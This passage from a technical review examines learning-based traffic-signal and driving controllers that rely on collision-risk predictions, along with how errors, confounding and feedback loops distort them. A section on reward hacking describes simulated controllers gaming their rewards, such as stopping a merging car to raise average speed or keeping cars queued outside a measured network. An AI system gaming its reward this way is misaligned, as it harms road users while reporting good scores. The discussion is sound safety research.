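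A third controller treated every conflict as a certain crash. Its predicted safety cost rose to about 210,000 dollars per hour, which far outweighed the delay cost in the reward, and delay nearly quadrupled. Even the more realistic model is biased toward longer waits at red, because stationary cars have few conflicts and waiting therefore lowers the predicted cost.

### Safety rules instead of predictions

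A designer can also impose road-safety rules on the learner. *SafeLight* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2023) uses US guidelines on when a junction needs a protected left turn, which has its own green arrow so that drivers don't have to find a gap in oncoming traffic. Under one rule, the turn should be protected if the 85th-percentile speed of oncoming traffic exceeds 45 miles per hour.

Du and colleagues tried the rules in several parts of the controller. One version blocks an unsafe choice by turning the left-turn signal red. Others penalise unsafe choices in the reward or in the loss (the error that training minimises). They also gave the learner the rules as an extra input, which brought no clear benefit.

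Du and colleagues made simulated drivers more likely to ignore vehicles already in the junction so that enough collisions would occur. The table shows averages over ten runs in one of their tests.

| Controller | Average delay (seconds) | Collisions per run |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed timings | 27.4 | 7.0 |
| Learner rewarded only for traffic flow | 10.7 | 24.5 |
| Weighted sum of separate values, as in Gong's method | 25.5 | 7.3 |
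| Weighted sum of delay and safety rewards | 20.0 | 0.8 |
| Rules as a veto | 16.6 | 0.2 |
| Rules in the loss | 13.1 | 3.8 |
| Rules in the reward | 16.6 | 0.0 |

The learner that ignored safety cut delay by 61% compared with fixed timings but had 3.5 times as many collisions. The veto removed almost all of these collisions and kept more than half of the time saved. Since the rules require no crash forecast, a risk model for signals should have to outperform them before anyone credits it with a safety benefit. None of the controllers described above that were rewarded for predicted conflicts or crashes was compared with such rules.

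The veto still allowed a few collisions. In some, a car turned left on green while an oncoming car drove through on yellow. In others, a car entered on yellow and was still in the junction when crossing traffic started moving. The left-turn rules don't cover the seconds between phases. Preventing these collisions would require rules on yellow and all-red times, or a way to predict when a particular car will not stop.

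### Robot vehicles in a network

In some simulated city networks, self-driving "robot vehicles" manage the traffic at junctions without signals. Within 30 metres of the junction, each robot vehicle chooses "go" or "stop". The human drivers behind it have to follow its lead, so its decision works rather like a small traffic signal.

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (Islam and Li, 2025) added a risk signal to this arrangement in a simulated network of 18 junctions in Colorado Springs. For each direction, the software counts the vehicles about to enter on conflicting paths, divides by five and caps the result at 1. The robot vehicle receives this threat score as an observation. If it chooses "go", its reward also falls by half the score, so two conflicting vehicles reduce the reward by 0.2. A fixed safety rule overrides dangerous "go" decisions,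 and each override reduces the reward by a further 1.

Islam and Li measured safety by the conflict rate, the share of "go" decisions that this rule overrode. They compared their controller with an earlier one by Wang and colleagues.

| Robot vehicles | Earlier controller | With threat score | With threat score and rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 16.5% | 15.7% | 20.0% |
| 50% | 24.0% | 20.7% | 23.6% |
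| 60% | 22.1% | 8.3% | 5.6% |
| 70% | 17.4% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| 80% | 15.3% | 7.3% | 5.8% |
| 90% | 20.6% | 2.9% | 2.6% |

The threat score made little difference when 40% or 50% of vehicles were robots, but a large difference at 60% and above. Rerouting sends robot vehicles towards streets that will soon have too few of them. With 40% robots, rerouting led to a higher conflict rate than the earlier controller, perhaps because it left too few robot vehicles at other junctions.

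These figures measure how often the vehicles tried something dangerous, not how often they collided. The new controller also had a penalty for unequal queues, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the threat score. Fewer overrides are still useful, because a controller that rarely triggers its safety rule depends less on that rule being perfect.

*Analyzing Collision Rates in Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, 2025) counted collisions in a simulated network of 14 junctions. Some junctions had fixed-time signals, and robot vehicles managed traffic at the others. The table gives the share of the 7,897 vehicles that collided at least once in a 1,000-second run.

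| Robot vehicles | 12 robot-managed, 2 signalised | 10 and 4 | 8 and 6 | 6 and 8 | 4 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.58% | 1.56% | 1.48% | 3.14% | 3.14% |
| 40% | 0.67% | 1.15% | 1.95% | 2.16% | 3.39% |
| 60% | 0.88% | 0.79% | 0.63% | 1.27% | 2.48% |
| 80% | 0.60% | 0.59% | 0.88% | 0.75% | 1.06% |

Collisions generally became rarer with more robot vehicles and fewer signals, but not always. For example, with eight robot-managed junctions, the collision rate rose from 1.48% to 1.95% when the share of robot vehicles increased from 20% to 40%.

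Fan also tested two changes that should make any network safer. Removing a quarter of the vehicles lowered the collision rate in 13 of the 20 combinations but raised it in the other seven, all with at least 40% robots. Replacing left turns with straight movements lowered the rate in 14 combinations. In the network with ten robot-managed junctions, however, it raised the rate at every share of robots, and more than doubled it, to 1.33%, when 80% of vehicles were robots.

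Fan trained a separate policy for each setting, so chance differences in training could explain some of these exceptions. They could also be real, since a policy may learn different behavior when traffic changes. Either way, a city could not assume that a familiar safety measure would still work under such a controller. The collision rates are far too high to represent real streets. Even the lowest rate in the table means about 47 vehicles collided in under 17 minutes.

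Fan's controller has a reward based on waiting time and actual collisions, and it uses no risk prediction. The printed safety term multiplies −1 for a collision by a negative weight, which would reward collisions. This may be a misprint, as with Dong and Guo's formula, so the sign is worth checking in the released code before reusing the reward.

### One controller for a simulated city

*Safety Prioritized, Reinforcement Learning Enabled, Traffic Flow Optimization In 3D City-Wide Simulation* (Nuthakki, 2025) simulates a small city in the game engine Unity, with 46 traffic lights and 879 vehicles. Collisions in this simulation result from speed, weight and limited vision, whereas most traffic simulators program cars to avoid each other. One central controller sets the vehicles' speed limits and how long lights stay green, between 5 and 60 seconds. It loses 1 point for a serious collision and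 0.01 for any collision between vehicles, and gains 0.01 when a vehicle passes through a junction.

Serious collisions fell from 424 to 106 per run, and all collisions between vehicles fell from 5,082 to 1,046. The average vehicle also travelled about 4.5 times as far, so serious collisions per kilometre fell by around 94%. Nuthakki attributes most of the improvement to the timing of the lights rather than to the speed limits.

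Nuthakki made collisions very common so that differences would show up in short runs. The simulation classifies a collision as serious if the vehicle stays stuck for more than 30 seconds, so better traffic flow can turn a "serious" collision into a minor one by freeing the vehicle sooner, without making the impact gentler. Like Fan's controller, this one learned from collisions after they happened. That was feasible because the simulation produced thousands of them, but a controller on real streets would have almost none to learn from.

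### Where a forecast can enter signal control

A signal controller can use a forecast to choose which direction gets the green light, as well as to calculate its reward. *FutureLight* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) predicts traffic from the routes that drivers have entered into navigation systems. Suppose two cars are waiting to go north–south and one to go west–east. A controller that observes only current traffic would give north–south the green light, but west–east is the better choice if four more cars will arrive from the west and east within 30 seconds.

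FutureLight uses the forecast in three parts of the learner. The predicted traffic in each lane joins the state, and predicted congestion changes the reward. The forecast also improves the estimate of an action's value, by combining simulated rewards for the near future with a learned value for everything after that. In outline, with $n$ simulated steps, the estimate is

$$\hat r_1 + \gamma \hat r_2 + \ldots + \gamma^{n-1}\hat r_n + \gamma^n V(\hat s_n)$$

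where $\hat r_1$ to $\hat r_n$ are the simulated rewards, $\hat s_n$ is the predicted situation after them, and $V$ is its learned value.

FutureLight aims to shorten travel times and does not predict collisions. The same structure could use collision forecasts by adding predicted conflicts in each lane to the state and a penalty for expected crash harm to the simulated rewards. Forecasts would suit signal control well because a long red light may cause harm only when the next group of cars reaches the queue.

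The forecast depends on the signals, however, so the program has to update it whenever they change. For New York, Xu and colleagues cut the time for these repeated simulations from 48 minutes to 0.6 minutes by recalculating only the affected routes. Collision forecasts would probably take longer, because they depend on the movements of individual vehicles, not just the number in each lane.

### Predictions that warn road users and extend clearance times

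A city can use collision predictions at a junction without letting a learning algorithm control the signals. UCLA's *Stopping road collisions before they happen* (December 1, 2026) announces InfraShield, a project that will use roadside cameras, radar and other sensors to predict road users' movements and identify likely crashes. The system could warn drivers and pedestrians through roadside lights or sounds, phones or connected vehicles. In an emergency, it could also change the signals to give people more time to clear the junction. The announcement describes the predictions as AI-based but does not mention reinforcement learning.

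This design could address the collisions that remained under SafeLight's veto, in which a car was still crossing when the signals changed. A false alarm also does fairly little harm, because holding all the lights red for two more seconds delays the waiting drivers slightly, whereas a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. Too many false alarms could still teach people to ignore them.

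The US Federal Highway Administration is funding InfraShield through a three-year, $5.7 million contract. The researchers will test it on a closed course in Northern California and then at real junctions. They aim to reduce collisions by 10% to 25%, much less than most of the reductions reported in simulation. Checking whether they reach that goal will require crash records from before and after installation.

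## What does a controller learn from wrong risk predictions?

A controller can learn well from risk predictions with random errors, because the errors largely cancel out over many training runs. Errors that recur in the same kind of situation do not cancel out, so the controller learns them as if they were real features of traffic. A controller that picks the manoeuvre with the lowest predicted risk also tends to pick one whose risk the model has underestimated.

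### Errors that cancel and errors that recur

A risk prediction has three parts:

$$\hat p = p(s,a) + b(s,a) + \varepsilon$$

Here $p$ is the true risk of action $a$ in situation $s$, $b$ is an error that recurs whenever the controller takes that action in that situation, and $\varepsilon$ is a new random error each time, with an average of zero. If $\varepsilon$ has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, averaging over 10,000 visits to the same situation reduces that to 0.02 points but leaves $b$ unchanged.

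*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) analyzes REINFORCE, a basic method that estimates from complete simulated runs how to improve a policy. It proves that if reward noise averages zero, the estimate stays correct on average, and the variance added by the noise shrinks as the number of runs grows. A systematic reward error can push the policy in the wrong direction however many runs there are. For the same total compute, many runs with a noisy but fast reward calculation may therefore work better than a few runs with an accurate one, but only if the noise averages zero.

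The errors of a trained risk model rarely average out. The model is usually a fixed function, so it makes the same error whenever it receives the same input. If it underestimates the risk to motorcyclists, it will still do so after ten thousand runs. Even when errors do average out, this helps only during training. A planner or a veto acts on individual predictions, so a single random error can let a dangerous manoeuvre through.

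An error that is the same everywhere can also change behaviour. Suppose predicted risk has a weight of 1,000 in the penalty, each second of delay adds 1, and the model overestimates every risk by 0.01 percentage points. At ten steps per second, the error adds 1,000 × 0.0001 × 10 = 1 to the penalty for each second. This doubles the penalty for waiting for a gap, so the car becomes more willing to turn at once, even though the model overestimates the danger.

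Yes-or-no alarms cause a different problem. With a detection rate $d$ and a false-alarm rate $f$, an alarm goes off at an average rate of

$$f + (d-f)\,p$$

With $d$ = 90% and $f$ = 5%, the difference in alarm rate between two actions is 85% of the difference in their true risks. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) finds that, in language-model training, reward errors of this kind weaken the learning signal and lead to a worse final policy. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) shows that a learner can correct for such errors by estimating the true reward from the noisy one.

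The larger danger is that the error rates differ between actions. In the left-turn example, the collision risk is 0.2% for going at once and 0.05% for waiting. If the false-alarm rate is 6% for going and 5% for waiting, this one-point difference is almost seven times the real difference in risk, so the controller would mostly learn to avoid false alarms.

### The optimiser's curse

Suppose a car compares ten manoeuvres that each have a true collision risk of 5%. The errors in its predictions are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The car chooses the manoeuvre with the lowest predicted risk. On average, that prediction is 1.54 standard deviations below the true risk, so the chosen manoeuvre appears to have a risk of about 5 − 1.54 × 2 = 1.9%.

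Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect. It grows with the number of options:

| Manoeuvres compared | Average underestimate, in standard deviations | Apparent risk of the chosen manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 3.9% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 3.3% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.7% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.9% |

The effect does not depend on the errors being normally distributed or the true risks being equal. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof, which for risks becomes

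$$\mathbb{E}[\hat p_{\text{chosen}}] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\hat p_{\text{safest}}] \;=\; p_{\text{safest}} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[p_{\text{chosen}}]$$

The controller chooses the manoeuvre with the lowest predicted risk, so that prediction is no higher than the one for the truly safest manoeuvre. Because each prediction is right on average, the average prediction for the safest manoeuvre equals its true risk, which is no higher than the true risk of the chosen manoeuvre. The predicted risk of the chosen manoeuvre is therefore, on average, no higher than its true risk, and usually lower.

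When all ten manoeuvres are equally dangerous, it makes no difference which one the car picks. The harm comes from comparing the predicted risk of that manoeuvre with something else, such as a veto threshold. A veto with a 2% threshold would block any given manoeuvre 93% of the time, but if the car always proposes the one with the lowest prediction, the veto would allow it about half the time.

When the true risks differ, the car may also choose the wrong manoeuvre. For three manoeuvres with risks of 3%, 5% and 7% and the same errors as before, the car picks the safest one 73% of the time and underestimates the risk of its choice by an average of 1.1 points. If the risks are four points apart instead of two, these figures improve to 92% and 0.4 points. All these figures come from a 2007 correction by Smith and Winkler, whose original paper had greatly understated the effect for options that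 differ in value.

The effect is smaller when the options share the same error. If the model has missed a motorcycle, it may underestimate the risk of all ten manoeuvres by the same amount, which favours none of them. The car then chooses sensibly among the ten but may still set off when it is unsafe.

### Two propositions about planners

Qu and colleagues apply this reasoning to the planner in SAFER. Let $J(a)$ be the score that the model gives a candidate plan, $J^*(a)$ the score the plan would really achieve on average, and $e(a) = J(a) - J^*(a)$ the model's error. Let $\hat a$ be the plan with the highest predicted score and $a^*$ the truly best plan. Their first proposition is the result mentioned earlier, that the planner overestimates its chosen plan by at least as much, on average, as it loses by not choosing the best one:

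$$\mathbb{E}[e(\hat a)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[J^*(a^*) - J^*(\hat a)] \;\ge\; 0$$

The proposition assumes a fixed set of candidates, non-random true scores, and a model error that averages zero for every candidate. This average is over all the models that training could have produced from different random data, but each car uses only one of them.

The second proposition holds for any single model and needs no assumption about average errors:

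$$0 \;\le\; J^*(a^*) - J^*(\hat a) \;\le\; e(\hat a) - e(a^*)$$

If the model overestimates the chosen plan's score by 4 points and underestimates the best plan's score by 3, the chosen plan is at most 7 points worse than the best one. Errors on other candidates matter only if they change which plan has the highest predicted score.

Unlike the planner described above, the real one samples new candidates at every step and follows a weighted average of the 16 best, which can score lower than the best one. The assumption that errors average zero is doubtful for unusual manoeuvres. Qu and colleagues note that a planner tends to choose plans that the model overestimates, which are typically those missing from the model's training data.

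Without a risk penalty, the planner ran 5.7 red lights per 100 kilometres, compared with 1.3 for a controller that only imitated the expert. The planner's rate fell to 4.3 with the penalty, and to 1.3 after the model had also learned from the planner's own driving. The original model had probably overestimated the value of some plans that ran red lights, and further training corrected these errors.

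### Accurate models can still mislead

A model that performs well on past data can still greatly overestimate the benefit of a new policy. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) showed this with a simulation of refugee resettlement, designed so that no assignment of refugees to cities could raise employment above the level of random assignment. A standard method that used a model both to choose the assignments and to estimate their benefit estimated gains of about 60%.

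Bastani and colleagues also prove that such false gains can occur even with an accurate, stable and well-calibrated model, randomly assigned past decisions, and separate data for choosing and evaluating the policy. A model's errors may be small on past decisions but large on the decisions a new policy selects.

The risk a controller predicts for itself is weak evidence that the controller drives safely. The tests by Li and Okhrin and by Essa have this weakness. Counting simulated collisions avoids it because the count does not depend on the risk model.

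### Why braking can seem to cause collisions

A model trained on driving recordings can wrongly learn that braking raises the risk, because drivers brake in response to danger. The danger influences both the braking and the outcome, which statisticians call confounding.

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 recorded moments are dangerous. Drivers brake hard in 90% of the dangerous moments and 1% of the harmless ones. In a dangerous moment, braking hard cuts the chance of a collision from 20% to 5%.

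| Moments | Braked hard | Collisions | Did not brake hard | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 900 | 45 (5%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| Harmless | 990 | 0 | 98,010 | 0 |
| All | 1,890 | 45 (2.4%) | 98,110 | 20 (0.02%) |

Braking reduces the risk to a quarter in the dangerous moments, but overall the collision rate is more than 100 times as high after hard braking as without it. A model that can recognise the danger from its input could learn the true effect of braking, although it would have only 100 dangerous moments without hard braking to learn from. If the driver reacted to something missing from the input, such as a child's face behind a parked car, more data of the same kind would not correct the model, and a controller that used the model's predictions would learn not to brake.

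Qu and colleagues added a constraint to prevent this. During training, they copy each recorded sequence of 16 actions and lower its acceleration command by a random amount between 0.1 and 0.5, on a scale from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle). The world model predicts what would follow the copy, and the risk head estimates the collision probability by each step. For collisions, the training penalty is

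$$\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16} \max\left(0,\ \hat p_k^{\,\text{more braking}} - \hat p_k^{\,\text{recorded}}\right)$$

If the model predicts a 30% risk at some step with more braking and 20% without, that step adds 0.10 to the sum. If the predicted risk is lower with more braking, the step adds nothing. The method does not require knowing what would have happened if the car had braked harder. It also doesn't teach the model how much braking helps, so a model that predicts the same risk in both cases satisfies the constraint.

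The penalty changes only the risk head. If the penalty could also change the world model, training might satisfy the constraint by making the recorded drive seem more dangerous instead of correcting the predicted effect of braking.

The constraint ignores the risk of being hit from behind and the danger of stopping halfway through a left turn, in the path of oncoming traffic. Qu and colleagues switched it off when SAFER learned from its own driving in MetaDrive, because the other vehicles there follow recorded paths and can run into a car that slows down. This problem is partly due to the simulator, since real drivers would often brake in time, but a driver following too closely might not. The constraint's effect is unclear because the ablation had no version without it.

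### Vehicles that wait too long

A false alarm makes an action seem more dangerous than it is. If predicted risk can veto an action, the effect of a false alarm depends on how long it lasts. Suppose a car makes ten decisions per second during a three-second turn, and each decision has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm. Then 79% of turns will have at least one interruption, but most interruptions will last only a tenth of a second. A false alarm caused by a shadow or a parked lorry may last as long as the car waits there, so the car may never make the turn.

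SAFER became more hesitant after Qu and colleagues retrained it with more pedestrian encounters and other new data. Pedestrian collisions fell from 8.8 to 5.5 per 100 kilometres, but the share of drives that ended because the car was stuck for 90 seconds rose from 6.6% to 11.0%. It isn't clear that false alarms caused the increase in stuck drives. In a sample of the retrained system's collision-free driving, the predicted collision probability stayed below 4%, which limits the risk penalty to 2 points. The predicted rewards may have made the car hesitate instead.

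Waiting is not always safe either. Qu and colleagues list earlier results in MetaDrive for TD3, a standard reinforcement-learning method, and for a version with a limit on safety violations. TD3 completed 73% of the road on average and crashed in 19% of runs, while the limited version completed only 6% and crashed in 23%. Some of the crashes probably happened because the traffic in these tests was recorded and could not react, so a vehicle would drive straight into a stationary car.

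### Missed, mistimed and unequal risks

When a model underestimates a risk, the controller learns to take it. The effect is largest when the errors concern one kind of road user, and such errors may not show in the overall figures. Suppose a set of recorded encounters led to 86 collisions with vehicles and 14 with pedestrians, and a model predicts 93 and 7. The total of 100 is correct, but a controller trained on these predictions treats pedestrian collisions as half as likely as they are. It would accept about the same delay to avoid a 2% risk of hitting a pedestrian as to avoid a 1% risk of hitting a car.

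Qu and colleagues checked for such differences in 21,287 simulated collisions from SAFER's training data. Of these, 12,961 involved vehicles, only 2,896 involved pedestrians, and the other 5,430 were with fixed objects or could not be attributed. For each group, they sampled 150 collisions and gave the model the driver's actual actions up to the impact.

In the last second before a collision, the risk head gave a probability above 50% of a collision within 1.6 seconds in 97% to 100% of vehicle cases and 95% to 97% of pedestrian cases. The gap between vehicles and pedestrians was much larger when the model also had to predict that the collision would happen no later than it did. On this test, it predicted 73% of vehicle collisions from 1.6 seconds before impact and 90% from 0.1 seconds before, compared with 51% to 61% of pedestrian collisions over the same period. These collisions came from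 the training data, so accuracy on new ones could be lower.

Such timing errors matter because SAFER's planner penalises early collisions more than late ones. If the model predicts with certainty a collision at the fourth of 16 steps, the planner deducts 40.6 points from the plan. If the model wrongly places the same collision at the twelfth step, the planner deducts only 15.6 points. A test that only checks whether the model predicted a collision would count both predictions as correct.

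The model may time pedestrian collisions poorly because it has difficulty predicting when pedestrians will move. In a separate test, Qu and colleagues selected moments when the presence of a pedestrian near the car's path was about to change. An earlier version of the world model correctly predicted the situation 1.6 seconds ahead in 57% of these cases, while assuming no change was correct in 51%. For traffic lights about to change colour, the model was correct in 77% of cases and assuming no change in 3%. More pedestrian data may help, but a person's decision to step into the road will sometimes be hard to predict from earlier movements.

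### Has reward hacking happened in driving?

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, give a definition of reward hacking that experiments can test. Let $R$ be the reward used in training, $R^*$ the reward that reflects what the designer really wants, and $J$ the expected return. A change from policy $\mu$ to policy $\mu'$ is reward hacking if

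$$J_R(\mu') > J_R(\mu) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{R^*}(\mu') < J_{R^*}(\mu)$$

By this definition, wrong predictions alone are not reward hacking. SAFER's risk penalty reduced actual pedestrian collisions and raised the overall driving score, so adding it did not cause reward hacking by those measures. The hand-written risk term of Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues is harder to judge, because it reduced collisions but made the car leave the road more often. Successful crossings increased, so it is not reward hacking if they are the goal, but it could be if leaving the road meant driving onto a crowded pavement.

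Several simulated traffic experiments show reward hacking or something close to it. In the clearest example, a motorway merge simulated by Pan and colleagues, the controller stopped the merging car to raise the average speed. They tried four imperfect rewards in simulated traffic, and three led to worse results on the real goal. One penalised lane changes too little, one replaced journey time with speed, and one measured speed only near the merge. A designer could make similar mistakes with risk by giving collisions too little weight, using time-to-collision instead of expected harm, or measuring risk at only one junction.

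Pan and colleagues also found that the training reward and the real goal were strongly correlated in most of their experiments, including some in which the controller exploited the difference between them. A correlation between predicted risk and crashes in ordinary driving therefore does not rule out reward hacking. The harmful behaviour sometimes appeared suddenly as the neural networks got larger, so good behaviour in a smaller controller is only limited evidence that a larger one will behave well.

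In *Simulation to Scaled City* (2018), an automated vehicle blocked cars from entering the simulated road network. The reward penalised stopped and very slow cars only after they had entered the network, so the queue outside did not reduce it. A signal controller penalised only for conflicts within its own junction could similarly increase its reward by keeping traffic in the streets leading to it.

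*Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two other failures. With a large reward for speed, the simulated car accelerated constantly and soon crashed. A later version kept changing lanes until the researchers added a reward for driving in the rightmost lane.

A controller can behave badly without exploiting any error, because the designer's reward itself favours the behaviour. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) calculates how often a vehicle can crash before published rewards score driving below standing still. Under one of them, driving scores higher as long as there is more than one successful one-kilometre trip for every three crashes, which is about one crash every 0.83 kilometres.

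None of these examples involves a learned collision forecast. Agents have exploited learned reward predictors in video games, so a car could plausibly do the same with a risk model. It might learn to stop where a parked van blocks its camera's view of a pedestrian crossing because the predicted risk is lower there. SAFER's crashes despite low predicted risk could be due to its planner exploiting errors in the model or to the selection effect described earlier.

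### Training with disturbed observations

Some researchers disturb a controller's observations during training so that it learns to cope with errors. In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) train a simulated car together with an adversary, a second learner that tries to make the car crash. The car observes its own motion and up to six nearby vehicles, and controls only its acceleration. The adversary can alter these observations a limited number of times per run, so it has to learn when an error would be most dangerous. For each attack, it chooses a target acceleration, and an algorithm calculates a disturbance that pushes the car towards that acceleration.

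The car learns from both normal and disturbed driving, and a constraint limits how much its choice of action may change when the adversary alters an observation. With the standard traffic density and size of disturbance, the collision rate was 3.67%, which Wei and colleagues report is 46.1% lower than the comparison methods' rate. Across all their tests, the reduction was at least 22.66%. When the adversary could attack at every step, the car succeeded about as often as the best earlier methods and had 26.83% fewer collisions.

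The same approach could prepare a controller for errors in a predicted risk that it receives as an observation, but it would not correct a risk penalty that is wrong in the same way throughout training. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, the reward always registered real collisions correctly, so the car could learn which of its reactions to false observations were dangerous. If the reward underestimates the risk to motorcyclists, the car will learn to take that risk, even if it copes well with disturbed observations.

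## What happens when the controller changes the traffic it predicts?

A controller that acts on predicted collision risk changes the traffic that later training data comes from. If engineers retrain the risk model without recording what the controller did, the model can rate dangerous conditions as safe because the controller prevented crashes in them. Its predictions may then settle at a misleading value or swing between high and low. Much of the research on this feedback loop concerns hospitals, where doctors act on risk scores. The evidence from driving comes from simulation.

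### Performative prediction

A prediction is performative if it affects the outcome it predicts. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, traces the standard framework to a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues. In ordinary machine learning, training examples come from a fixed distribution. In performative prediction, they come from a distribution $D(\theta)$ that depends on the model $\theta$ in use. Retraining replaces the current model $\theta_t$ with the one that has the smallest average error $\ell$ on the data collected while $\theta_t$ was in use:

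$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it influences returns the same model. Retraining converges to a stable model if the model's influence on the data is small compared with the curvature of the error function, which is how sharply the error rises as the parameters move away from their best values. The proof requires a smooth, strongly convex error function, which neural networks usually don't have.

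Hardt also analyses a simple linear case. Applied to a junction, let $s$ be the number of crashes per year if nobody responds to the forecast, and let each predicted crash change the actual number by $\beta$. The next forecast is then

$$f_{t+1} = s + \beta f_t$$

$\beta$ is negative when the response prevents crashes. Retraining converges to a stable forecast of $s/(1-\beta)$ if $\beta$ is between −1 and 1. With $s = 10$ and $\beta = -0.5$, successive forecasts are 10, 5, 7.5 and 6.25, and they approach about 6.7. With $\beta = -1$, they alternate between 10 and 0 forever.

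Including older data can dampen these swings. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) reports that using data from earlier rounds improves convergence in theory and in experiments. In the alternating example, forecasting the average of all past years would give 10, then 5, and would stay at 5.

Another remedy is regularisation, which adds a penalty $\delta f^2$ on large predictions. This divides each new forecast by $1+\delta$, so retraining converges whenever the size of $\beta$ is below $1+\delta$. With $\beta = -1$ and $\delta = 1$, the forecast settles at 3.3 crashes per year, half the 6.7 that actually happen.

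Hardt shows that engineers can undo this bias by calculating $\beta$ from two retraining steps. Without regularisation, $\beta$ is the ratio of successive changes in the forecast. If the forecasts are 10, 5 and 7.5, the changes are −5 and +2.5, so $\beta$ is −0.5 and $s$ is 10. The calculation fails if traffic also changes for other reasons between the steps. Crash counts at a single junction are also too noisy for this calculation, so a city would have to pool data from many junctions.

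### Stable does not mean safe

A prediction is stable if it matches the traffic that results from acting on it, but that traffic can still be dangerous. Suppose a navigation app steers cyclists away from any street where it predicts more than 1.5 collisions per million trips. On one street, the risk is 1 per million when there are many cyclists, because drivers look out for them, and 2 per million when there are few, because drivers pay less attention. If the app predicts 1, many cyclists use the street, and if it predicts 2, few do, so either prediction comes true. Both are stable, but the second leaves each remaining cyclist with twice the risk.

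*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* describes medical prediction models that harm patients when doctors use them, yet stay accurate while doing so. Accuracy after deployment is therefore not enough to show that a collision-risk model makes streets safer.

### A junction that loses its treatment

Suppose a junction has ten crashes a year, and a protected left-turn phase would reduce them to five. The phase delays traffic, so the city uses it only where the model predicts more than seven crashes. Each year, the city retrains the model on the latest crash count.

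| Year | Predicted crashes | Protected left turn | Actual crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | No | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | Yes | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | No | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | Yes | 5 |

No prediction is stable here. Predicting more than seven crashes triggers the treatment, which results in five crashes, while predicting fewer removes the treatment and results in ten.

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, prove a similar result for responses that grow smoothly with predicted risk. Successive scores eventually oscillate between two values if the response is strong enough, and otherwise converge to a score that includes its own effect. They compare this to flu vaccination, which can make the risk of flu look so low that vaccination seems unnecessary. They also show that a better method of fitting the model can make its actual performance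 worse.

The same difficulty arises in healthcare. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes the fourth version of SPARRA, a Scottish score for the risk of emergency hospital admission. General practitioners could already see scores from the third version, and their responses may affect the outcomes that the new version predicts.

Recording the treatment lets the model split the series 10, 5, 10 and 5 into two estimates, ten crashes without the protected turn and five with it. The city can then keep the protected turn as long as preventing five crashes is worth the delay. In the notation used earlier, the model estimates the risk of an action, $p(s,a)$, instead of the average risk under past decisions. *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models* makes the same point about Covid-19. A model that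 ignores treatment predicts what will happen if doctors keep treating patients as they did in the training data, so its predictions become biased once doctors use them to change treatment.

The record alone is not proof that the treatment caused the improvement. Suppose the junction averages seven crashes a year without treatment, and the year with ten was unlucky. If crashes then fall to a long-run average of five, the before-and-after difference is five a year, although the treatment prevents only two. Cities tend to treat junctions after bad years, so this error would be common. Liley and colleagues suggest more detailed causal models, controlled interventions, or a hold-out group in which nobody acts on the score.

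### A prevented crash looks like a false alarm

Suppose a calibrated model predicts a 10% collision risk in each of 1,000 moments. If the car didn't respond, about 100 would end in a collision. The car brakes and prevents 80 of these, so only 2% end in a collision and the model seems to overestimate the risk fivefold. If engineers retrain it on these outcomes without recording the braking, it will predict 2%. A veto that intervenes only when the predicted risk exceeds 5% would then stop intervening, and the collision rate would return to about 10%.

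*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes the same problem in medicine. A model predicts dangerously low blood pressure, doctors treat the patient in time, and the prediction seems wrong because the treatment prevented the drop.

Successful prevention can also reduce the AUROC, which measures how well a model separates dangerous cases from safe ones. Suppose the example also includes 10,000 moments with a 1% risk, in which the car drives as usual. Without braking, there are 200 collisions, half of them in the high-risk group, and the AUROC is 0.71. With braking, there are 120 collisions, 20 of them in the high-risk group, and the AUROC falls to 0.54. An engineer who looked only at the AUROC might remove a system that had prevented 40% of the collisions.

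In SAFER's simulated drives, Qu and colleagues found 315 moments when the risk model predicted a collision probability above 50% for the manoeuvre copied from the expert driver. In 98% of these cases, the planner chose a manoeuvre that the model classified as safe, and in 92% of the 315, no collision followed within three seconds. The planner may have prevented many collisions, or the high-risk predictions may have been false alarms. Finding out would require returning the simulator to each moment and carrying out the rejected manoeuvre.

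Older safety systems can distort the data before a new model is in use. *The early warning paradox* (Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) uses data from King's College Hospital in London to show that researchers can get paradoxical results when they evaluate new models without accounting for existing warning systems. Recordings from cars with automatic emergency braking could cause similar problems. A model trained on them might learn that closing in fast on a stopped car is fairly safe, because the automatic brakes usually prevented the crash.

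### Risk that moves, and vehicles that react alike

A controller may reduce risk on the streets it monitors by moving traffic to other streets. The simulated vehicle described earlier moved congestion out of the measured area by keeping cars queuing outside its road network. A risk-based controller might move crashes in the same way. This is conjecture, but simple arithmetic shows how it could happen.

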